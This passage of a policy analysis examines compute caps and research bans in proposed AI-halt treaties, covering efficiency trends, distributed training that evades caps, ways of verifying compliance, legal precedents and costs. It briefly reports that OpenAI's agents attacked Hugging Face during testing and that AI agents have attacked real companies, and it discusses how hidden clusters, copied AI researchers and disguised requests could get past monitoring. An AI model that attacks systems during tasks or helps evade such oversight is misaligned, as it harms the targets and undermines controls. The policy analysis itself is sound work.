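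Spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder to find, though it does not reduce the compute needed. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows whether these methods can keep up with frontier training runs. A low cap is easier to evade this way than a high one, because a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP is far smaller than a frontier run.

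### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Even if nobody evaded a limit, it would weaken as methods improved. The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. It comes from a study of 231 language models, described in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that used statistics to distinguish gains due to better methods from gains due to greater scale. The study found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes.

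Scher's estimate is much higher, although a faster rate makes the cap he advocates harder to maintain. He looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of benchmark scores, he fitted a line through the first model to reach it and every later model that did so with less training compute than any before. The compute needed fell each year by a factor that ranged from about 2 at one score to 30,000 at another, with a median of 16. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data came to 57. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20 and gave an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

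The two studies differ so much partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only gains in pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of text. Scher also counts gains from later training, distillation and longer reasoning. And he measures how quickly followers match an ability that somebody has already demonstrated, which is easier than reaching it first.

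Scher's method is also sensitive to odd cases. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appear in the data as a tenfold improvement in a week, though xAI had probably just used its chips less efficiently than Anthropic. Grok 4 and GPT-5 appear as a fivefold improvement in a month, which would compound to 240-million-fold in a year. One critic argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and another unusually large model. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up and forecast that the compute needed to reach one benchmark score would fall about 13-fold in a year.

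Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times, and stresses that few models have both a reliable compute figure and comparable test scores.

How long a limit lasts depends heavily on how fast we assume the compute needed for a given ability will fall. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ FLOP after log 100 ÷ log r years.

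| Annual fall | Basis | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI newsletter's best guess for all training | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | Scher's median for catching up | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average for catching up | 1.1 |

If the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold each year, as originally assumed, the draft agreement's 16-chip limit would have to drop below one H100 within three years to keep that capability out of reach. At Scher's later guess of 20-fold a year, it would have to drop that far within one year.

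Better hardware might not arrive in time to help. Ansari finds that the tools most needed for a treaty, such as chips that securely count their own operations, are among the least developed. One estimate in the paper is that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and putting enough of them into use would take another four. Over those five and a half to eight years, even a threefold annual fall in the computing power needed for a given ability would add up to a 400- to 6,600-fold fall.

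### Gains that need large training runs

All these calculations assume that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that it is often wrong.

They took a small modern Transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Because their benefits overlapped, together the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold in small runs. The study behind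 the threefold figure had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes. To reach an easy target, an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, and extending the trend to a large run of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and data added a factor of 3.7, and the other improvements 2.6:

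352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain came from just two changes, both of which are worth more in larger runs.

This helps the case for a cap. Much of the apparent progress from a steady flow of new ideas may have come from using a few ideas on ever larger computers, and those gains would stop growing if compute did. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their estimate of the total efficiency gain for large runs works out at about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Small runs gained less than 100-fold over the same 11 years, so at that slower rate another 100-fold fall in the compute needed would take more than 11 years.

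There are good reasons not to rely on the slower rate. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the total depends on extending a trend across several powers of ten. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and attributed much of the measured progress to better data. If cleaner data helps small runs as much as large ones, a cap will not prevent those gains. The Qwen models show how much a developer could improve models trained near the cap in less than eight months.

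A cap would not undo past gains either. The draft agreement's limit is nearly 80 times the compute used in the calculation's 2023 training run, so developers would keep most of the Transformer's advantage.

### If AI does the research

Scale matters even more if AI takes over the search for better methods. An automated laboratory might produce ideas much faster than people do, but a cap would stop it from trying them in larger training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate an extreme case with a simple formula:

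capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. If AI progress worked this way, a cap on training compute would eventually stop even a very fast automated researcher from increasing capability.

But the economists also suggest that progress may have favoured large runs because researchers expected to have more compute every year and found methods that suited them. A lasting cap would give people and AI systems a strong reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because frontier developers have never had to work for long with a fixed amount of compute.

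Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI research is close to speeding itself up without any additional people or chips. In their model, this happens if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which its models gained about 16 points:

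4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9 percent a point

The economists think the staff's figure is probably too high, which would put the true value even further below 15 percent. They also cite an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

This suggests that compute was still limiting automated research when they wrote in September 2026. But they expect the 9 percent to rise, and METR published its evidence of faster progress at Anthropic the following month. A cap would be most valuable if AI could do research well but still needed larger training runs to benefit from it. It would be much less effective if AI could find methods that work well in small training runs.

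### How long a limit could hold

A reporting threshold can tolerate many of these problems because its mistakes do little harm. But a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Regulators would have to examine more and more ordinary models while missing smaller ones with abilities that used to require a frontier training run.

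Hooker would adjust the threshold automatically to catch a set percentage of each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. A percentage would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but it would catch the same share of models even if all of them became more dangerous. Heim and Koessler point out that a threshold could need to move in either direction, down as algorithms improve or up if evidence shows that models above it are harmless. Compute can remain a useful first filter if regulators revise the threshold regularly and can also review smaller models that do unusually well in tests.

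The effect of a cap depends largely on how far below the frontier it is. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft agreement would allow. Developers who obeyed that cap would need 5.7 years to match Grok 4 if the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, 2.7 years if it fell tenfold and 1.5 years if it fell 60-fold. Until then, a model trained from scratch under the cap would be no more capable than existing models. Letting models reason for longer and training old models further could shorten the delay. Once developers caught up with the old frontier, progress would probably slow, because they would have no stronger model to learn from.

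Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would provide no such delay. The cap is about twice Grok 4's training compute, so developers could immediately use each efficiency gain to build a model more capable than any existing one.

A low cap could therefore slow AI development for perhaps two to six years, and for longer only if governments kept lowering it. Each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under inspection. Neither cap could prevent superintelligence indefinitely while researchers were free to improve their methods, so the treaty drafts also restrict research.

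## Can research on algorithms be restricted?

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they propose it because better methods could still make models that comply with a compute cap more capable.

They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, roughly two years of ordinary progress. People also learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

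Supporters of a halt have differed on how necessary limits on algorithmic research are. In July 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* described them as helpful, but perhaps not needed to delay dangerous AI by decades. A year later, *The Closing Window* concluded that governments would probably need some of these limits to hold AI back for more than a few months.

### What the draft agreement would forbid

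Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make cheating harder to detect. It lists four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train
- methods for training a model outside monitored sites or evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
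- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the Coalition Technical Body would classify such research as "controlled" or "banned". Controlled research could continue if the researchers' government monitored it and let the division review it. Nobody could carry out banned research, and member states could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The ban covers all these activities so that nobody can evade it by dividing a project between countries, for example by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

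Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

Under Article IX, each country would need an enforcement agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and station auditors in the riskiest organisations.

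Scher and colleagues think restricting algorithm research is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The drafters expect that penalties may have to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating deliberately pursuing superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They would also pay researchers to do other work, much as an international centre employed Soviet nuclear scientists on peaceful projects after the Cold War so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

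### Three methods near the boundary

Applying Article VIII to existing methods shows how much would depend on the officials who interpreted it.

| Method | What it does | Would the draft restrict it? |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | Trains one model on groups of chips that exchange data only occasionally, so they can be far apart | Yes, because it would help people train outside monitored sites |
| FlashAttention | Carries out a standard step in a Transformer faster, with the same result, by moving less data around the chip | Probably, but the wording is ambiguous |
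| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people prefer | Depends on the purpose |

FlashAttention makes training faster without reducing the arithmetic required. It would not help a developer get a better model out of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the owner of a hidden cluster could use it to reach that total sooner. The draft restricts methods that dramatically reduce the "computational resources" needed, which could mean operations or hours of chip time. The drafters' notes support a broad reading, since the stated aim is to cover anything that makes AI more efficient to train.

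RLHF is harder to classify. Developers use it to make models better at following instructions, which makes them more useful for almost everything, and to train them to refuse dangerous requests. Officials could permit research on refusals and forbid research on following instructions, but an improvement found for one would often work for the other.

### How much computing power a new idea needs

If every new method required huge experiments, the limits on chips would restrict research without a separate law. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether new methods require such experiments. It catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. Barnett chose these two models because they were leading open models whose developers had explained their methods in detail.

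For each improvement, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. He then checked how many of the improvements fell within various limits. Restricting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019.

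The Transformer would easily have qualified. Its inventors' experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 40 percent of top speed, eight H100s could repeat them in an afternoon:

8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

(4 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (3.2 × 10¹⁵) = 12,500 seconds, or about 3.5 hours

The draft agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so its chip limit alone would have stopped no more than about half of these discoveries. The limit would have stopped ZeRO, a way to spread training across many chips. ZeRO took very few operations to develop, but its inventors needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s to test it.

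Barnett's figures probably understate the compute behind each discovery, because papers rarely report failed experiments and a method that works on a small model often has to be tested on a much larger one. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the gains from the most valuable improvements grow with scale. Barnett's study also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer, so half the improvements may not account for half the progress. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would design smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

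Chip limits may become more effective at restricting research if developing new algorithms keeps taking more computation. Among improvements that took a significant amount of computation, the total computation used was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if the trends continued, the median improvement would need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s by 2028. For now, governments could not rely on chip limits to stop research and would have to find out what researchers were doing.

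### Twenty-eight ways to check

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance with a research ban. He does not try to settle which research the ban should cover.

| Aim | Number | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, spying, interviews, sting operations | Research needs few chips and leaves little physical trace |
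| Monitor organisations that have declared themselves | 12 | AI review of their code, resident auditors, checks before publication | Inspectors must be sure they are seeing all the work |
| Check how declared chips are used | 5 | Looking for new methods in training runs, scanning what people ask models to do | The checks do not reach hidden chips |
| Stop dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading | 3 | Preventing the release of AI that can do research, securing existing methods | Companies probably cannot keep out a determined state |

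One of the most promising ways to restrict research on algorithms is to inspect training runs for new methods, because this does not require finding secret laboratories. A group might invent a better training method on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and governments would be monitoring nearly all large clusters. Inspectors there could approve only known methods and ask where an unfamiliar one came from.

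Projects that stayed small would be much harder to catch. Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable, and knows of no way to find them all. He includes lie detectors in his catalogue, but notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

He expects the law itself to stop much of the research, because most people would not risk prison, investors would withdraw and the work would become disreputable. He informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies. Neither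 figure comes from data. It would also matter who continued the research, since a secret government project would have far more money and chips than a few defiant academics.

Even a leaky ban could gain time. Take Epoch AI's guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, so that a 100-fold fall takes two years. Suppose effort drops to a tenth. If progress slows in proportion, the same fall takes 20 years. If the remaining researchers concentrate on the best ideas, progress might slow only with the square root of effort:

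2 ÷ √0.1 ≈ 6 years

Keeping a compute cap effective for six more years would be useful, but the calculation assumes that less research gets done when fewer people are willing to do it.

### When the researchers can be copied

A ban on research works partly because people fear prison, need salaries and talk to their colleagues. None of this applies to a copy of an AI model. Once a model can do AI research well, a secret project needs chips and a copy of the model, but hardly any human experts, who might refuse to join or might report the project. So interviews and employment records would reveal much less.

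The chips need not be numerous. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent of top speed perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ for each token:

(6.4 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 32,000 tokens per second

That could support about 600 copies, each generating 50 tokens a second. In practice there would be fewer, because models often use chips less efficiently when answering than when training. The copies' experiments would also need some of the chips. Scher notes that researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow the copies down.

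AI systems that do research would in some ways be easier to supervise than human researchers. Inspectors could use software to read everything a model wrote on monitored chips, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a scientist wrote. Developers could also train models to refuse forbidden research, but users might disguise their requests.

Scher would first try to prevent anyone from developing such models. An agreement might limit computer code to 5 percent of the training data and require models to score low on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and the rule would also make future models worse at ordinary programming. This approach may come late, because OpenAI judged in September 2026 that it already had an automated research intern, and the draft agreement would let people keep using existing models.

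### What happened to earlier restrictions

Before the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The German programme might have gone quite differently had its scientists known the American result, according to a history of nuclear secrecy quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). This suggests that withholding even one finding can matter when few people can rediscover it.

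The US made this kind of secrecy law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The government tested the law when *The Progressive* magazine planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked the article. The judge doubted that anyone could build a bomb from it but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly banning the article would seriously harm press freedom, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation.

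Within months, other newspapers published the information about the hydrogen bomb, the government abandoned its case against *The Progressive*, and the magazine printed its article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Yet only five countries had the hydrogen bomb that year, about 26 years after the first American test, and the judge noted that building one took a large, sophisticated industry. Secrecy had helped limit its spread, as had the difficulty of getting the materials. *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a review of such precedents, adds that nuclear secrets were easy to recognise and hard to work around. AI methods have neither property, and people can test many of them on rented hardware.

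Encryption is technically closer to AI algorithms, because it too consists of mathematics and software. The US controlled its export as a weapon. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. Later rules generally let people export printed code freely, but not the same code on a floppy disk.

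Bernstein sued and won at first. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges found that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion over scientific expression, with no review by a court. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, though people often cite the case as proof that code is protected speech. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing could take place. In 2003 a judge ruled against Bernstein because he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

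Export controls led American companies to sell weaker encryption abroad, but they did not stop the ideas from spreading. Anyone could download PGP, a free program with strong encryption. Businesses also needed encryption for online trade, which created commercial pressure against the controls. The pressure against restricting AI research would be much greater.

Biologists have restricted their own research. In 1974 a group of American scientists called for a pause in experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At Asilomar in California the next year, they agreed on guidelines that ruled out the most dangerous experiments and let others proceed with precautions. This shows that scientists may accept limits when they share the fear behind them and can resume most of their work. But *Restricting Dangerous Research* notes that Soviet scientists carried on during the pause.

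The Soviet Union also ran a secret biological weapons programme for two decades after signing the 1972 treaty that banned it. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. This precedent weakens the case that spies and whistleblowers would quickly expose a secret AI project. Unlike the biological treaty, the draft AI agreement provides for inspections, but either founding member could block an inspection of its own sites.

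### What American free-speech law would allow

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects academic research. Mark and Scher think it probably also protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. It probably does not protect a model's parameters, which are machine instructions that no human reads as an argument.

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens rather than punishing it afterwards. To block publication, the government must show that it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The Supreme Court applied this test in 1971 when it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher believe that enforcing secrecy for AI research would have to meet the same test. They noted in 2025 that AI's destructive power, unlike the atomic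 bomb's, had not been demonstrated. AI agents have since attacked real companies, but a court would still have to connect a paper on faster training to a catastrophe several steps later.

Licensing the release of models would be easier to defend. The government would need clear standards, quick decisions and court review, and would have to justify each refusal. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to listed terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the US. Mark and Scher think this ruling would help a government trying to keep dangerous models from spreading, especially if it could cite the risk of biological weapons.

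| Measure | Probable position under the First Amendment |
|---|---|
| Limiting the chips available for experiments | Hardware is outside its scope |
| Ending public funding for certain research | Few obstacles; the US paused funding for some virus research from 2014 to 2017 |
| Licensing the release of models | Allowed with proper safeguards |
| Forbidding publication of an algorithm | Unconstitutional unless the government meets the strict test |

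These are predictions, since the Supreme Court has never ruled on "born secret" information or AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supervised the work on *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) and presents the analysis as a starting point on a subject outside the institute's expertise.

For the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by restricting funding and publication, because most researchers want to work within the law. In the US, restricting funding would be fairly easy, but restricting publication would be difficult because it is the part of research that the Constitution protects most strongly.

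### Safety research and open science

AI safety researchers study general-purpose models and change how they behave, often with the same methods that make the models more capable. Banning those methods could slow the research that is supposed to make it safe to end the halt.

Scher and colleagues want alignment research to flourish, and the "controlled" category would let officials permit sensitive projects under supervision. Much safety research would raise no difficulty, because studying why an existing model gives deceptive answers, for example, does not usually make the next model cheaper to train. Researchers could not test their ideas on more capable models, but the agreement is meant to prevent those models from being built.

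This reply is less convincing for methods such as RLHF. Supervision would also require officials to predict what a project might lead to, which Scher concedes is inherently difficult. He warns that even well-meaning governments could damage legitimate research by applying the rules badly, and that other governments might use the rules to suppress it deliberately.

Restrictions would also hinder open science. Computer scientists often share code as they write it, and those in sensitive fields would have to submit their results for review before sharing them. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so limits on publication would mainly affect universities and developers of open models. A ban on the research itself would affect the companies as well, but inspectors would need access to their code to enforce it. Scher proposes having software examine the code and report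 only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets if the software were reliable.

Officials would still have to decide how broadly to define the forbidden research. A narrow definition would let developers present work on capabilities as work on safety, and a broad one would stop some real safety research. Researchers often would not know in advance whether a method for making a model more obedient would also make it more capable.

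## What the controls would cost, and who would gain power

Opponents expect these controls to slow safety research. They also expect people to lose medical and economic benefits, small companies and universities to struggle with the rules, governments or large firms to gain too much power, and rivals to overtake any country that holds back. A control that does little harm in one of these ways may do severe harm in another.

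### Benefits that people would lose

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". In ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), he argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He says the benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative, so safety work should continue alongside development. He had earlier proposed monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems, according to ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025). Castro gives no figures for the ban's cost.

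Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that developers should normally be free to experiment without permission. He says that if they must first prove a product harmless, the public loses products it never hears about, and developers lose the chance to learn by trial and error. He cites nuclear power and advanced aviation as fields where American regulation stopped that learning. He also thinks the remedy for a dangerous technology is often a better technology, though he accepts precaution for some uses, such as pervasive facial recognition by police. His argument about learning holds only if people survive the errors, and advocates of a halt deny that they would.

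Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to put numbers on the medical benefit. The philosopher notes that 170,000 people die every day, and supposes that a safe superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People alive now would then live about 1,400 more years on average, instead of 40. If building it carries a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it still lengthens the average life when:

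(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97 percent

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the acceptable risk would fall to about 33 percent.

Both results compare building superintelligence at once with never building it. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, the best delay is often a few years, and longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He counts only people alive now, so his calculation leaves out the loss of future generations. Under his formula, killing 97 percent of people to give the survivors 1,400 years each would count as an improvement, because average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls such arguments for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom's calculation is a fair challenge to a halt with no end date, since most people who are now old or ill would die during a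 delay of several decades.

Lost income is harder to estimate, because some economists expect modest gains from AI while others model explosive growth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how fast businesses reorganise around it and how much it speeds up invention.

The economist Charles Jones offers a way to compare such losses with the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head (about $85,000). He then makes a rough estimate of how much a country should spend on making AI safer, relative to what it consumes:

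0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The first number is based on the assumption that spending 1 percent more would cut the risk by 0.01 percent of its level. The second is the risk of extinction, and the third is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. In most of the cases Jones tried, a country should spend at least 1 percent of its GDP on reducing the risk, which for the US is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026). The exceptions combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

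Jones's calculation is about safety spending, not a cap or a ban, but the value he places on life allows a rough test of a cap. Suppose a cap lasts ten years and holds American growth to 2 percent a year.

| Yearly growth without the cap | Income lost per person over ten years | Cut in extinction risk that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | About $5,300 | 0.05 percentage points |
| 3% | About $54,000 | 0.5 percentage points |
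| 10% | About $540,000 | 5 percentage points |

The table assumes that the economy catches up as soon as the cap ends. It leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for a cap, and the lives that better medicine would save, which would weaken it. Medicine could matter a great deal. Jones found in earlier work that people could reasonably accept quite a large risk of extinction if AI also cut death rates. The more growth people expect from AI, the more costly they should expect a cap to be. But explosive growth would probably require the kind of AI that people most fear losing control of, so large benefits would likely come with large danger.

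### Small companies and universities

Complying with a reporting rule mainly takes time. From the New World, a newsletter critical of AI regulation, cites an estimate by Will Rinehart that a single American reporting rule might take a business up to 1,140 hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost $171,000. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $70 million, so the reporting would add about a quarter of 1 percent. A startup would notice the expense, but few startups train models of that size. The burden would grow if governments lowered the threshold or passed dozens of overlapping rules. Thierer testified to Congress that small technology companies already struggle with confusing and costly requirements.

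Delays can cost companies more than the paperwork does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay costs the owner of an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. That is a loss to the owner, not to society as a whole, but it shows why a slow licensing office or a moratorium on construction would hurt companies with little money in reserve.

The draft international agreement would affect universities well below its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A laboratory running eight H100s at 40 percent of top speed would need about ten years to reach the cap, but only five weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where supervision begins. Many academic projects would therefore stay legal but need permission from two governments.

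### Companies that keep full access

Licensing may strengthen the companies it is supposed to restrain. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) points out that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen or an AI model, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the model itself from the public and let people use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The company's staff keep full access. They can retrain the model, study how it works and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Ambitious people then try to steal the model, or to get a job at the company or on the licensing board. Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, thinks the resulting imbalance of power could destroy a society and might be impossible to undo.

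He would regulate harmful uses instead, make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and encourage open models so that defenders have the same tools as attackers.

The gap in access that Howard predicted partly exists, even though the US has no licensing law. Anthropic and OpenAI both limited new models to selected partners in 2026. Howard's alternative, a law on commercial uses, now looks weaker. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and such a law would probably not have covered that.

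A compute cap would limit insiders as well as outsiders, so it would not widen the gap in the way Howard describes. But it would protect companies that already own large models, because newcomers who obeyed a low cap might need years to match them. Until then, those companies could sell their models without new competitors.

Regulators may also come to protect the companies they supervise. In the 1970s the economist Alfred Kahn ran the agency that set American airline routes and fares, and concluded that it was so attached to the existing airlines that only abolishing it would help passengers. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses his experience to argue against government ownership of AI companies. The same risk applies to a licensing board, but hardly at all to an office that only receives reports.

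### Could the controls lead to tyranny?

The most serious charge against controls on compute is that they could themselves cause a permanent catastrophe. It comes from *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* by thedavidsj, who helped to advise the US government on chip export controls and supports some of them. The post argues that whoever controlled the world's supply of AI chips would have enormous power, at a time when many democracies are weakening. Rulers could use that power to make their own position permanent. A society without freedom and full of suffering might be worse than extinction, so slowing AI down is not necessarily safer.

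Supporters of chip controls often compare them to controls on uranium. thedavidsj replies that inspectors can make sure uranium goes only to power stations without watching anyone who uses the electricity. Chips, unlike uranium, are a general-purpose technology, so an inspector has to know how people use them. thedavidsj spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

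Supporters of a halt reply in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* (If Anyone Builds It) that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. The treaty they want would forbid governments, too, from building superintelligence. They also think controls adopted now need not intrude on ordinary people, because frontier training still takes huge numbers of specialised chips.

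The blogger Scott Alexander defends a milder scheme, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", under which the US and China would slow development together. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he compares this to the American rules for Xanax, an addictive medicine that still costs about $14 a month. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent and that the industry would become one of the most heavily regulated in the country. He says the Trump administration adopted several similar rules in January 2026, such as identity checks on chipmakers' customers, with little public protest.

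Alexander also argues that an unregulated race would concentrate power more. If one company wins, it could collect most of the income that now goes to human workers, and it would then merge with its government, take it over or be taken over by it. Plan A tries to prevent this by holding every company to the same rising limit and making them all publish their training methods. Its designers predict about ten companies with at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Five cloud companies already own most of the world's AI compute, but the single winner is still a forecast, as is the permanent dictatorship that thedavidsj fears.

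Under Plan A, either Washington or Beijing could eventually switch off the chips in any registered data centre, which would give both governments leverage over every country that relied on AI. Alexander concedes that the plan's ban on training new open-weight models is a real loss of freedom, and that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the rules that spread power. Bostrom warns that if a national pause exempted the armed forces, AI work would move to the military, with less public oversight.

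The faster training methods improved, the more intrusive a halt would become. The 16-chip limit would affect few people at first, but might eventually have to cover home computers. Restricting research could spare most computer owners, but officials would have to watch scientists much more closely.

### What export controls have done to Chinese AI

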